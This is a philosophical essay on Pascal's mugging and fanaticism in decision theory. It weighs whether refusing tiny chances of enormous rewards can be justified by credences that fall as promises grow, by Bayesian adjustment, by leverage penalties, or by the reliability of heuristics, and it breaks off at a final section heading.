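A St Petersburg player may give the top prizes no weight because nobody could pay them. That player disbelieves the offer, which is different from ignoring a small probability. Someone who refuses to give Pascal's mugger their wallet may reason similarly, concluding from the size of the promise that it is false. If they are right, refusing has the higher expected value, and no heuristic has overridden their preferences.

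### Bigger prizes usually come with longer odds

Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, found that larger payoffs came with smaller chances in all six kinds of real gamble they examined. The pattern was very regular in roulette, life insurance and 34,443 bets on British horse races. It was looser in the others, including dairy breeding and academic publishing. Bulls whose daughters were expected to earn dairy farmers the most profit tended to have sperm with lower conception rates (a correlation of −0.39), and psychology journals with more citations per article tended to accept fewer papers (−0.26).

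Bigger prizes usually come with a lower chance of winning, largely because of competition. A bookmaker who offered big prizes at good odds would go broke, and one who offered small prizes at bad odds would have no customers. Gambles therefore tend to be close to *fair bets*, in which the chance of winning equals the price divided by the payout. A $2 ticket for a $100 prize should win about 2 per cent of the time. Pleskac and Hertwig call estimating unknown odds from the price and payout the *risk–reward heuristic*.

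In one study, 138 students who had just earned $2 could spend it on a draw from a basket of 100 numbered marbles. Each group was offered a prize of $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, and nobody told the students how many marbles would win. Those offered larger prizes guessed that fewer marbles would win. About 200 people in an online survey did the same with imaginary prizes of up to $100. In a third study, students in Basel chose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles and an urn with an unknown mixture. When a red marble paid 10 francs, 63 per cent preferred the known urn, and when it paid 1,000 francs, 81 per cent did, as one would expect if they suspected that the unknown urn held few red marbles when the prize was so large.

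But the guesses fell much too slowly as the prize grew to protect anyone from a mugger. Going by the slope that Pleskac and Hertwig fitted, an eightfold increase in the prize, from $2.50 to $20, cut the students' estimated odds of winning by a factor of only about 1.5. The larger prizes therefore looked like better deals, and more students paid to play for them (58 per cent for $2.50, 85 per cent for $20). Online, the share willing to play rose from 14 per cent for the smallest prize to 56 per cent for the largest. People might have been more sceptical of a man in an alley than of a university laboratory, which could clearly afford $20.

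### How fast does credence have to fall?

Suppose Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver N days is c/N^a, where c is his credence in a promise of one day and a measures how quickly his credence falls as the promise grows. The expected gain is then

N × c/N^a = c × N^(1 − a).

As the mugger promises more, the expected gain keeps rising if a is below 1, stays the same if a is 1, and falls if a is above 1. The table shows the expected gain in days when c is 1 in 1,000.

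| a | Promise of 10⁶ days | Promise of 10¹⁸ days | Promise of 10³⁰ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |

Pascal's wallet is worth one day to him, so he should pay once the offer's expected value exceeds one day. If a is 0.9, he can safely turn down 10¹⁸ days, but a large enough promise would still make paying worthwhile. If a is 1 or more, no promise is large enough.

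The marble guesses correspond to an a of roughly 0.2. A perfect user of the risk–reward heuristic would have an a of 1 and think every offer fair, which gives no reason either to pay or to refuse. But real gambles are usually a little worse than fair. American roulette players lose about 5 cents of every dollar they bet, on average, and the horse bets lost an average of 16 pence in the pound. Someone who had learned from gambles like these would expect the mugger's offer to be slightly bad and refuse it.

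There is a decent argument that credence should fall steeply as the promised prize grows, because a liar can add zeros effortlessly, whereas someone who means to keep the promise has to find the extra days. But this doesn't settle whether a should be 0.9 or 1.1 for promises of 10¹⁸ days, which nobody has any experience of. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends credences that fall with the prize as the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger, but concedes that at some rates of decline we should still take certain long shots.

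### Should Pascal have named a number?

Bostrom's mugger gets around all of this by asking how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. If Pascal gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger keeping every promise, he must give at least that probability to the mugger keeping a promise of 10¹⁸ days. His credence can't fall below 10⁻¹⁶ for larger promises, and each additional zero makes the offer ten times better.

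Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He won't give any odds until he hears the prize, because whoever names a number second can always name a bigger one. The mugger reasonably replies that Pascal can form an opinion of a man's powers before hearing what the man promises, and can lower it afterwards.

This reply helps Pascal as well. If a swindler is more likely than a real magician to offer 10¹⁸ days for a wallet, then hearing the offer should reduce Pascal's credence below 10⁻¹⁶. His credence would have to fall more than a hundredfold to make the deal a bad one, which doesn't seem unreasonable. An offer of 10⁴⁰ days would be harder to refuse on these grounds, because Pascal would have to think a swindler more than 10²⁴ times more likely than a magician to make it.

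Pascal could instead deny that anyone's powers are unlimited. He could give some credence to a magician who can deliver a thousand days, less to one who can deliver a million, and so on towards zero, with none for a magician who has no limit. His credence that the mugger would keep every promise, however large, would then be zero. This is consistent, but he would be certain that every magician has a limit, and no demonstration could change his mind. Bostrom's Pascal probably conceded too much, since nothing he saw in the alley favoured unlimited powers over merely large ones, but ruling out unlimited powers entirely is also a strong position.

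Hiller and Hasan's Pascal eventually offers a formula in which a promise of x days has a probability of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000). This makes his a effectively 1 and keeps the expected value of any promise below a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues silently promise the same. This makes the expected value infinite again. Pascal switches to a formula in which the probability falls exponentially, and the mugger asks whether he has any reason for it other than wanting to keep his wallet.

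Pascal has no independent reason to think extravagant promises improbable, which is a problem for the view that refusing is a judgement about the odds. If he picked his probabilities because he had already decided to refuse, they can't be what led him to refuse. He needs a reason he would accept even if it meant losing his wallet.

### Pulling wild estimates back towards experience

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives such a reason in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second rating more, because three good reviews could be a fluke. A sensible reader adjusts a rating based on little evidence towards the average for all restaurants.

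Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as a very unreliable review. Suppose that life has taught you to expect your actions to have a value of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1 (the units don't matter). Somebody tells you that paying has a value of X, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X. If both the prior (what you believed beforehand) and the error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, Bayes' rule averages the two figures and weights each by one over its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim a weight of 1/X²:

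Adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

After the adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, the more the mugger claims, the less his claim is worth. Karnofsky contrasts this with someone who feels cautious because they give the claim a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless. That person still values a claim of X at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases.

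The result depends heavily on the bell curve, whose tails are so thin that a value ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability of less than 1 in 10²². Good deeds don't seem to follow such a curve, since someone who helps develop a vaccine may easily do thousands of times more good than most people ever do. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment on the post that rough estimates need adjusting, but said neither a normal nor a log-normal prior suits the mugger's case.

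A prior with a fatter tail can reverse the conclusion. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the chance of a value beyond X falls as 1/X^a, and everything else stays the same, then the adjusted value of large claims depends on a. It rises with X if a is below 1, levels off if a is 1 and falls if a is above 1, matching the three cases in the table. Karnofsky's method shows how a sceptical prior would justify refusing, but we still have to decide how sceptical to be about values far beyond our experience.

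Karnofsky admits that he trusts his intuitions more than the formula, and expects that he would still object even if the formula turned out to be flawed. So the formula isn't why he refuses. His refusal still rests on a belief, because a gut feeling that a claim is false is a belief about the claim. He thinks such feelings draw on far more information than anyone can write down, which is plausible for someone who has investigated many disappointing charities. He also grants that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

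### The chance of being the one who decides

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for scepticism that doesn't depend on experience of swindlers or charities. If one person's choice determines what happens to N people, very few people can be in that position. So before looking at any evidence, you should put your chance of being that person at around 1 in N. This *leverage penalty* gives an a of exactly 1.

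Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) describes what would happen to someone who really believed this. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, for five dollars. The victim puts the chance that the offer is genuine at 1 in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and the victim refuses again, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome a probability that low. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They imply that humanity could one day have a googolplex of descendants whose existence depends on what people do now, so the victim has to reject the equations as well.

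Yudkowsky offers a partial solution. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The victim's credence then rises from 1 in N to a billion in N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected billion lives saved. The victim should therefore pay, despite being almost certain that the mugger is lying. With this penalty, the case for paying depends on how good the mugger's evidence is, not on how many lives he mentions.

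This seems sensible, though Yudkowsky is uneasy about handing over money because of a story one considers almost certainly false. If the sky opened, he would pay too, but he would also question whether his original probability should have been so low. Even with no evidence, a 1 in N chance of saving N lives saves one life in expectation, which is well worth five dollars. To avoid paying in that case, Yudkowsky has to add a second penalty, for complicated hypotheses. He could think of nothing better than combining the two penalties, but he called the proposal weak and expected others to find flaws in it.

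Yudkowsky's imagined conversation is also awkward in the same way as Hiller and Hasan's, because he infers what he believes from what he refuses to do. When the mugger asks whether he really thinks the probability is as low as 1 in N, Yudkowsky answers that it must be, given that he isn't paying, and calls this a "revealed belief".

The leverage penalty doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's dialogue, because the mugger promises all 10¹⁸ days to Pascal himself and nobody else's fate is at stake. Yudkowsky doesn't think the penalty is necessary there, because he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, which is enough to make the offer a bad one.

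### Someone might reward Pascal for refusing

In Hiller and Hasan's own solution, a stranger points out to Pascal that he might get a fantastic reward for refusing as well as for paying. One of the mugger's companions, for example, might be so impressed by his refusal that she gives him 10¹⁸ happy days. Pascal hadn't considered this only because nobody had mentioned it. Critics of the original Pascal's wager make a similar point when they say that some other god might reward unbelievers. If the fantastic rewards on each side are equally large and equally likely, they cancel out, and Pascal should refuse because he would keep his money.

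This solution would appeal to someone who wants to keep maximising expected value, since it doesn't ignore any probability just for being small. But the two sides have to balance almost perfectly. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, a difference in probability of slightly more than 10⁻¹⁸ is worth more than the wallet. *Pascal's Muggle* rejects this kind of reply because nothing requires such an exact balance, and the mugger's words must shift the probabilities at least a little.

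The mugger's offer may shift the probabilities against him. Hiller and Hasan point out that a being who could hand out quadrillions of days would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. This is a good reason to distrust him, but it would also upset the balance between the chance of a reward for paying and the chance of one for refusing. If a reward for refusing were now more likely by 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal would be keeping his wallet mainly for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, which is still fanatical even though it favours the choice he prefers.

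Perhaps Pascal should say instead that he has no idea whether these remote possibilities favour accepting or refusing. That seems true, and it may be a good reason not to let them decide the matter. But it relies on his evidence being too vague to support exact probabilities, which is different from the probabilities being equal.

### Planning for mistakes about the odds

Pascal could also doubt his own calculations. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), his friend Arnauld warns him that more muggers are about and urges him to decide in advance how to respond, bearing in mind that he may misjudge their honesty.

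In a simple case, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the real chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The muggers ask for his estimate and promise just enough to make the deal look 50 per cent better than fair. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, they promise 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth about 0.75 of a day, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, they have to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500. He should therefore refuse the muggers he thinks are more likely to be honest and pay the ones he thinks are less likely to be.

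In a more realistic version, the true chance that a mugger is honest is typically within a couple of orders of magnitude of 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal's estimates are typically off by about three orders of magnitude. Russell calculates that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, which would let him resist a mugger whose offer looked 100 times better than fair. This appears to be a slip, since the calculation uses a variance of 13/36 where the model gives 36/13. With the correct variance, Pascal should multiply the estimate by about 2.6 and pay, because rare cases in which the true chance is far higher than it seems dominate the average. He should turn down a hundredfold return only when he estimates the mugger's chance of being honest at more than about 1 in 300 million.

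The correction strengthens Russell's own conclusion. Allowing for mistakes changes how large the promised prize must be before Pascal should pay, but some prize is always large enough. Humility about tiny probabilities is therefore a poor defence of refusing. A person who might have overestimated a chance might also have underestimated it, and when the prize is this large, underestimating is the far worse mistake.

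### Offers with no mugger

Most of these arguments rely on distrust of the person making the offer. Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism opens with a case that has no such person, which he calls Dyson's Wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of making an enormous number of blissful lives possible.

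Some of the earlier doubts still apply. The researchers could be honest but much too optimistic, which is the kind of error Karnofsky's adjustment is meant to correct. Barrett's version rules this out by stipulating the odds, but readers may not fully accept the stipulation, particularly when the research concerns a mythical substance. Respondents to Pleskac and Hertwig's online survey inferred poor odds from big prizes even though the lottery was imaginary. However, nobody had told them the odds, so we can't conclude that people would disbelieve odds they had been given.

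In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour replaces magic with ordinary events. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret group is about to release a plague, and that the brewery's vaccine laboratory will lose its electricity unless someone buys another pint. The descendant gives the plague a chance of 1 in a billion and the rest of the story 1 in a million, for a combined chance of 10⁻¹⁵. If humanity survives, it could have 10¹⁶ future lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early anyway. Even then, the £2 pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation, or about 2,000 days.

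The stranger then explains that Pascal's problem arises even without a mugger. Driving to one shop takes Pascal past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange branding, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. Both stories are absurd, but they are probably not equally likely, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the slightest difference in probability outweighs anything Pascal wants to buy.

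Pascal's reluctance is easy to understand as a judgement about evidence. He can't tell which shop is safer, so he has no reason to choose between them based on the future of humanity. Dyson's Wager is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the research is at least meant to produce the good result. A donor might still worry that it could do equally vast harm, but they would need an argument to show that the two possibilities nearly cancel out.

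Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that people object to far-fetched stories and not to long odds. In one case, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children if you hand over your change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer, and he suspects many people would do the same.

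Snow in Los Angeles is improbable, but it fits our picture of how the world works. The spell could only work if that picture were badly wrong. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore outcomes that are possible only on theories of the world we barely believe. Probabilities alone don't capture this distinction, and it would explain why the mugger's offer seems so much worse than an ordinary long shot. But it does not make refusing a way of maximising expected value, because the spell still has some probability, which Kaczmarek allows us to leave out.

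A few people told Kaczmarek that they would feel free to refuse both offers, but even they found it especially strange that anyone should have to pay the man with the spell. Their answers suggest that the far-fetched story explains some of the reluctance but not all of it. We can't tell from a few informal reactions how much remains without the story. Barrett's strong intuition against funding the research also suggests that some reluctance remains without the spell, although a mythical substance is rather far-fetched too.

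### One in a million and one in ten quadrillion

People who refuse these offers take small risks seriously elsewhere. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face, and plenty of drivers wear a seat belt for a five-minute trip. A one-in-a-million risk of death is small on any one day, but someone who took it every day for 80 years would have about a 3 per cent chance of dying from it.

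If all 8 billion people on Earth each took one independent bet a day for 80 years, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of winning each bet, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that any of them ever won. The mugger's offer is worse in one respect, because the bets would not be independent. If there are no magicians, nobody will win however many people pay.

The size of a probability depends on how we describe the event, which is a problem for any cutoff between these two figures. Hiller and Hasan's mugger observes that he might knock Pascal out at any of a quadrillion instants in the next few seconds. The chance that he does so at any given instant is negligible, but Pascal is still wise to step back.

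Voting raises a further problem for a cutoff based on how small a probability is. In a close election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result may be around 1 in 10 million, and the result affects everyone in the country. If the country were ten times as large, the chance would be about a tenth as big but ten times as many people would be affected, so the expected benefit of voting would stay about the same. It is hard to see why anyone should start ignoring the chance of deciding the result once the population reaches a particular size.

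The voter's estimate also rests on evidence, since polls and past elections show roughly how often close results happen. Pascal came up with 10⁻¹⁶ because a stranger asked him for a figure. He could as easily have said 10⁻²⁰, which would have turned an excellent offer into a terrible one. Whether the estimate rests on evidence seems a better place to draw the line, and it makes refusing a real mugger quite reasonable. But it can't justify turning down Barrett's research project, where the donor knows that the chance is 10⁻¹⁸ as surely as a voter could know the odds of a tie. Someone who votes for the sake of a 1 in 10 million chance, accepts Barrett's figures and still won't fund the research must have some reason other than doubt about the odds.

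## If the refusal comes from a heuristic, is it a mistake?

A donor who accepts Barrett's figures but still won't fund the research may be able to say only that funding it seems absurd. Philosophers call such a reaction an *intuition*, something that seems true before anyone has argued for it. Wilkinson shares this intuition and suspects it is the most persuasive objection to fanaticism, but he thinks it deserves little weight because of how the mind produces it.

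That is a *debunking argument*. Someone who makes one doesn't need to show that the judgement is false, only that the person would probably have made it whether or not it was true. A bathroom scale that reads zero for anything under a kilogram will read zero for a feather. The reading is nearly right, but it is no evidence that the feather is light, because the scale would also have read zero for a paperback.

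### The argument and its premises

1. The intuition that one should refuse comes from mental processes that mishandle small probabilities and large numbers.
2. Those processes are unreliable guides to whether a tiny chance of an enormous reward is worth taking.
3. An intuition deserves little weight if it comes from an unreliable process and nothing else supports it.
4. So the intuition that one should refuse deserves little weight.

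Wilkinson's version is mostly about probability. He lists several well-known errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, and cites evidence that people often treat a 1 per cent chance as no chance at all. He calls that habit clearly foolish on reflection, and thinks the intuition against fanaticism may look foolish too once people examine it.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) give a similar warning, with more emphasis on large numbers. They agree that giving up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward seems wrong, but they distrust that feeling, writing that such gambles invite "a perfect storm of cognitive distortion". They cite people's aversion to losses and the survey about drowning birds.

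Russell and Isaacs don't conclude that Pascal should pay. They reject the preferences of anyone who, like Bostrom's Pascal, values a good in proportion to its amount without limit, because such a person makes self-defeating choices in games like St Petersburg. So one can distrust the intuition and still think something is wrong with the values Pascal professes.

### Do the biases explain the refusal?

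Several of the errors on Wilkinson's list are mistakes about how likely something is. People who commit the conjunction fallacy think a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. People who neglect base rates ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test. Such mistakes could distort Pascal's estimate of how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, but they can't explain why a donor declines to fund research after accepting that its chance of success is exactly 10⁻¹⁸.

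The habit of ignoring a stated 1 per cent chance is more relevant, but it is foolish largely because 1 per cent chances come up so often. Someone who ignored a separate 1 per cent risk every day would see three or four of them happen each year, whereas someone who ignored 10⁻¹⁸ risks would almost certainly never see one happen. Wilkinson could answer that the rare mistake matters just as much because 10²⁷ lives would be lost. But that answer assumes that the size of a mistake should be multiplied by its probability, which a person who refuses may reject.

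His better answer is that the mind works like the faulty scale. People who round 1 per cent down to zero will also round 10⁻¹⁸ down to zero, whether or not they should. We can easily check this for any particular donor. Suppose the research had a 1 per cent chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, and the alternative was still to save 1,000 for certain. A donor who refuses even then probably has a faulty scale, but one who would fund the research at 1 per cent and refuse only at far longer odds does not.

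Most people who reject fanaticism on principle would probably still fund an offer with a 1 per cent chance of success. Barrett lists some of the thresholds below which philosophers and mathematicians have proposed ignoring a chance. They range from Monton's 1 in two quadrillion to Buffon's 1 in 10,000, proposed in 1777, so even the highest is well below 1 per cent.

Barrett also has a case that helps with large numbers, in which the research has a 90 per cent chance of success and nothing else changes. Funding it now seems better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, so people must register that 10²⁷ is more than 1,000. But they needn't register how much more, because at 90 per cent anything above about 1,111 lives would justify the choice. A donor to whom 10²⁷ felt like a million would fund the research if its chance of success were above 1 in 1,000 and refuse if it were below that, which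 would look just like a principled dislike of long shots.

Some biases favour accepting the offer. Wilkinson himself says that people often overestimate a risk when examples come easily to mind, and prospect theory's weighting formula, which exaggerates small chances, favours paying the mugger. If Pascal tends to exaggerate small chances and refuses anyway, correcting the bias would make him refuse more firmly. People also feel losses more strongly than gains, which does favour keeping the wallet, but probably not by enough to explain the refusal. If losing the wallet counts 2.25 times as much as gaining one, an offer worth 100 wallets still outweighs the loss by about 44 to 1. This bias also doesn't apply to Barrett's donor, who loses nothing either way because both options save lives.

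Bias may explain why some people refuse, but it is a doubtful explanation for others. It fits someone who would dismiss a 1 per cent chance just as quickly, or who understands 10¹⁸ only as "a lot". We can't tell from a list of biases how many refusals are like that.

### Judging numbers too large to imagine

Philosophers have had much the same argument about ethical cases in which the numbers are enormous but nothing is uncertain. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, considers whether enough people each having a mildly annoying hangnail pain for one minute would be worse than one person being excruciatingly tortured for two years. Many people feel sure that no number would be enough. *Large number sceptics* think we should discount this feeling because nobody can imagine numbers that large.

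Pummer counts John Broome and Michael Huemer among the sceptics. Broome wrote in 2004 that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. He compared the problem to building bridges. People can judge by eye whether a log will hold, but they need engineering theory to span a broad river with steel and concrete.

Pummer grants that we can't imagine such numbers, and tries to work out what we would think if we could. He starts with amounts we can imagine: the torture seems worse than 4 years of hangnail pains, and worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of them. If some larger amount would eventually change our minds, he argues, our confidence should begin to fall as the total grows. For many people it doesn't fall at all, which suggests that they would still think the torture worse if they could imagine much larger amounts. The argument is weak in assuming that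 confidence would fall so early. Someone who would change their mind only at a trillion years would have no reason to become less confident between 4 years and 128.

This weakness is much worse for Pascal-style offers. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of saving some larger number. Someone who maximises expected value would take the gamble only if the prize exceeded 10¹⁸ lives, which nobody can imagine. A person can imagine a stadium of 50,000 people and feel sure of refusing, but an expected-value maximiser would be just as sure, and would still refuse if the prize were the lives of everyone on Earth.

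A more useful test would keep the numbers small and lower the probability gradually. A person could choose between saving one life for certain and a 1 in 10 chance of saving 100, then a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000, then a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000. Each gamble has an expected value of 10 lives. If the person grows steadily more reluctant, the size of the numbers can't be the cause, because even 10,000 people would fit in a small stadium. The person might still be mishandling the probabilities, but that is a separate mistake and easier to correct, for example by showing them one marked seat among a thousand.

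Other replies to the sceptics apply less well here. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that the usual experiments compare different amounts of the same harm, so they have little bearing on whether mild discomfort can add up to something worse than extreme suffering. That seems right about hangnails and torture, but Barrett's donor compares lives with lives, and Pascal compares days with days. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, addresses the psychological evidence more directly, including scope insensitivity, the limits of the brain's number sense and people's greater sympathy for single victims. He concludes that none of it is a convincing reason to distrust intuitions about large numbers in ethics.

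### The intuitions on the other side

If intuitions about tiny chances and huge numbers are untrustworthy, some arguments for fanaticism are weakened too. Wilkinson's first argument, which comes from Nicholas Beckstead, starts by comparing one life saved for certain with a 0.999999 chance of saving 10¹⁰ lives. The gamble seems better, and it also seems worth reducing the chance by another millionth of its value to save 10 to the power 10¹⁰ lives, a number with ten billion zeros. After about 41 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone has fallen below 10⁻¹⁸. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

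Each trade in Wilkinson's sequence gets its appeal from an intuition, but by the second step the number of lives is incomparably larger than anything in Barrett's example. The chance of success also drops each time, so we have to weigh the extra lives against the lost probability, and a sceptic about large numbers should doubt that we can. A fanatic might reply that we don't have to imagine the numbers, because we know that more lives are better. Pummer allows a similar move about pain. Even a sceptic can agree that 7 billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because more pains are worse if other things are equal. But this reasoning doesn't settle Wilkinson's trades, because the options also differ in probability.

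Giving up a millionth of one's chances for such a gain does look like an easy trade, however, and Wilkinson finds this the least compelling of his four arguments. The others depend more on abstract principles. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) suggests favouring such principles by giving less weight to the intuitions most open to bias, without giving up intuitions altogether. Transitivity involves no quantities, so a difficulty with large numbers can hardly explain why it seems true. A fanatic can reasonably trust it more than a gut reaction to a mythical substance. But the fanatic's case then rests mostly on the abstract principles, and the debunking argument only removes an intuitive objection to it.

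### Does reflection make the conviction stronger?

Barrett replied to Wilkinson that reflection strengthens the conviction against fanaticism. If so, the intuition has other support, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it just because a heuristic may have produced it.

Barrett has two implications of fanaticism in mind. The first involves a version of the St Petersburg game that creates happy lives instead of paying money. By standard reasoning, this gamble is better than any finite number of happy lives, even though it can only produce a finite number, so anyone who accepts that reasoning must value the gamble more than every result it could have. The second is that, given some modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to a guarantee of any finite value. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, so the fanatic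 would have to spend their life looking for actions that make it very slightly more likely.

The St Petersburg game is a better reply to Wilkinson than the apparent absurdity of chasing infinite value. People can find it odd that a gamble could be worth more than any outcome it could produce, even if they have no feel for the size of 10²⁷. The sense that chasing infinite value is absurd is another intuition about tiny chances and vast rewards, so it is open to the same suspicion as the original refusal.

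Barrett's claim that reflection strengthens the conviction is a psychological one, and his evidence is his own experience and a guess that most readers agree with him. Wilkinson also had the intuition that fanaticism should be rejected, but after thinking about it at length he wrote a defence of fanaticism. Philosophers may also be a poor sample. Someone who finds a conclusion repellent will naturally look for more arguments against it and will usually find some, so their confidence would grow even if their initial reaction had been a bias.

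To help settle this, researchers could take people who refuse Barrett's research project, explain the biases to them, and present the arguments for and against fanaticism in random order. They could then ask for a new decision immediately and again a few weeks later. The results would support Barrett's claim if most people still refused, felt surer than before, and gave reasons that did not depend on how large the numbers sounded. They would count against it if the people who understood the odds best were the most likely to change their minds, or if people mostly agreed with whichever argument they read last.

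### Where shortcuts work

A defender of heuristics would question whether the processes behind the refusal are unreliable. A rule that looks silly in a laboratory may serve people well where they normally use it. Gigerenzer (2019) argues in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) give the example of predicting the winner of a tennis match by picking the only player whose name you recognise. This ignores nearly everything about the match and still does quite well.

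Ignoring information can even make predictions more accurate. Thorstad and Mogensen explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

Expected predictive error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

The irreducible error is noise that no method can remove. Bias is a tendency to guess too high or too low, and variance is a tendency to give different answers when fitted to different data. Suppose you are predicting how many miles a car will last. Adding the driver's weight to a model that already includes the make and design reduces the bias a little but increases the variance by more, so your predictions get worse.

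Pascal's estimate of the mugger's honesty is much noisier than a driver's weight, since he could as easily have named a very different figure. Thorstad and Mogensen object to insisting on exact figures in such cases because people can't track the difference between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁴, so the decision ends up depending on a whim. They raise the same objection to probability discounting, since nobody can tell whether such a tiny chance falls above or below the threshold. A workable heuristic would therefore have to rely on something people can recognise, such as a stranger making an extravagant promise without evidence.

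A rule like that suits Pascal's situation in the alley well, because he has little time and little to lose, and most people who make such promises are swindlers. Thorstad and Mogensen think the effort we put into a decision should depend on the stakes. We should decide quickly whether to get out of bed, use a simple model to give away $500 (or let a better-equipped organisation decide), and use a detailed model to give away a billion. By this standard, Pascal may refuse on instinct, but Barrett's donor, who has a large sum to give, ought to think it through. Even if refusing is the right answer, the donor could reach it by a bad method, much as Thorstad and Mogensen's investor Frank buys the best available stock because mysterious voices tell him to.

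The defence of heuristics also fits the research project poorly for another reason. Gigerenzer thinks the formal axioms of rational choice apply, if anywhere, only in "small worlds", where we know every possible outcome in advance. His main example is a lottery, which he contrasts with planning a picnic, where anything might happen. The mugger's offer is more like the picnic. Barrett's case is a small world by design, with exact probabilities and no other effects, so being good at handling uncertainty gives a heuristic no advantage there. The donor still isn't obliged to fund the research, because someone with bounded utility can refuse and satisfy the axioms. But the defence is strongest for the mugger's offer, which Pascal already had good reason to disbelieve, and weakest for the research, which the donor can't refuse on those grounds.

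We also cannot learn from experience whether it is wise to ignore a 10⁻¹⁸ chance. Almost everyone who ignored such chances all their life would end up slightly better off, because they would keep what they would have spent and miss no prize. The habit would seem to work perfectly whether or not they would, on reflection, want to take the gamble. Gigerenzer and two colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of people whose preferences violate transitivity, and found no one who had been repeatedly exploited because of it. Gigerenzer cautions that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. That caution matters even more here, since researchers will never observe someone missing out on a prize that had a 10⁻¹⁸ chance.

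### What the argument leaves undecided

Suppose the debunking argument succeeds against Pascal. He learns that he would have kept his wallet even at odds of 1 in 100, and that he never grasped how large 10¹⁸ is. He should then trust his refusal less, but this does not show that he ought to pay. Wilkinson needs his other arguments to show that, and even those concern what is morally better. He thinks it quite appropriate for people gambling with their own lives to care about how those lives actually go, and that seems to be a good reason to refuse. So Wilkinson is not saying that Bostrom's Pascal should hand over his wallet for more happy days.

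Debunking also works better against beliefs than against preferences. If Pascal believes that the mugger is lying, he is either right or wrong, so it matters whether he formed the belief in a way that tracks the truth. A preference doesn't have to track anything. People who dislike coriander because of a gene are not mistaken about coriander. If Pascal keeps his wallet because he wants a decent chance of getting something in return, learning the psychological origin of that preference gives him a reason to reconsider it, but he may still have it afterwards.

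Pascal's stated values also came from a psychological process. He says that 10¹⁸ happy days would be exactly 10¹⁸ times as good as one. He can't have imagined 10¹⁸ days, so he presumably thought about a few days or years and extended the pattern. If nobody's intuitions about such large numbers deserve trust, then neither does his confidence that the pattern continues that far. A debunker who tells Pascal to pay because he values the days in proportion to their number is relying on a judgement at least as open to doubt as Pascal's reluctance to hand over his wallet.

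## Does the refusal survive careful thought?

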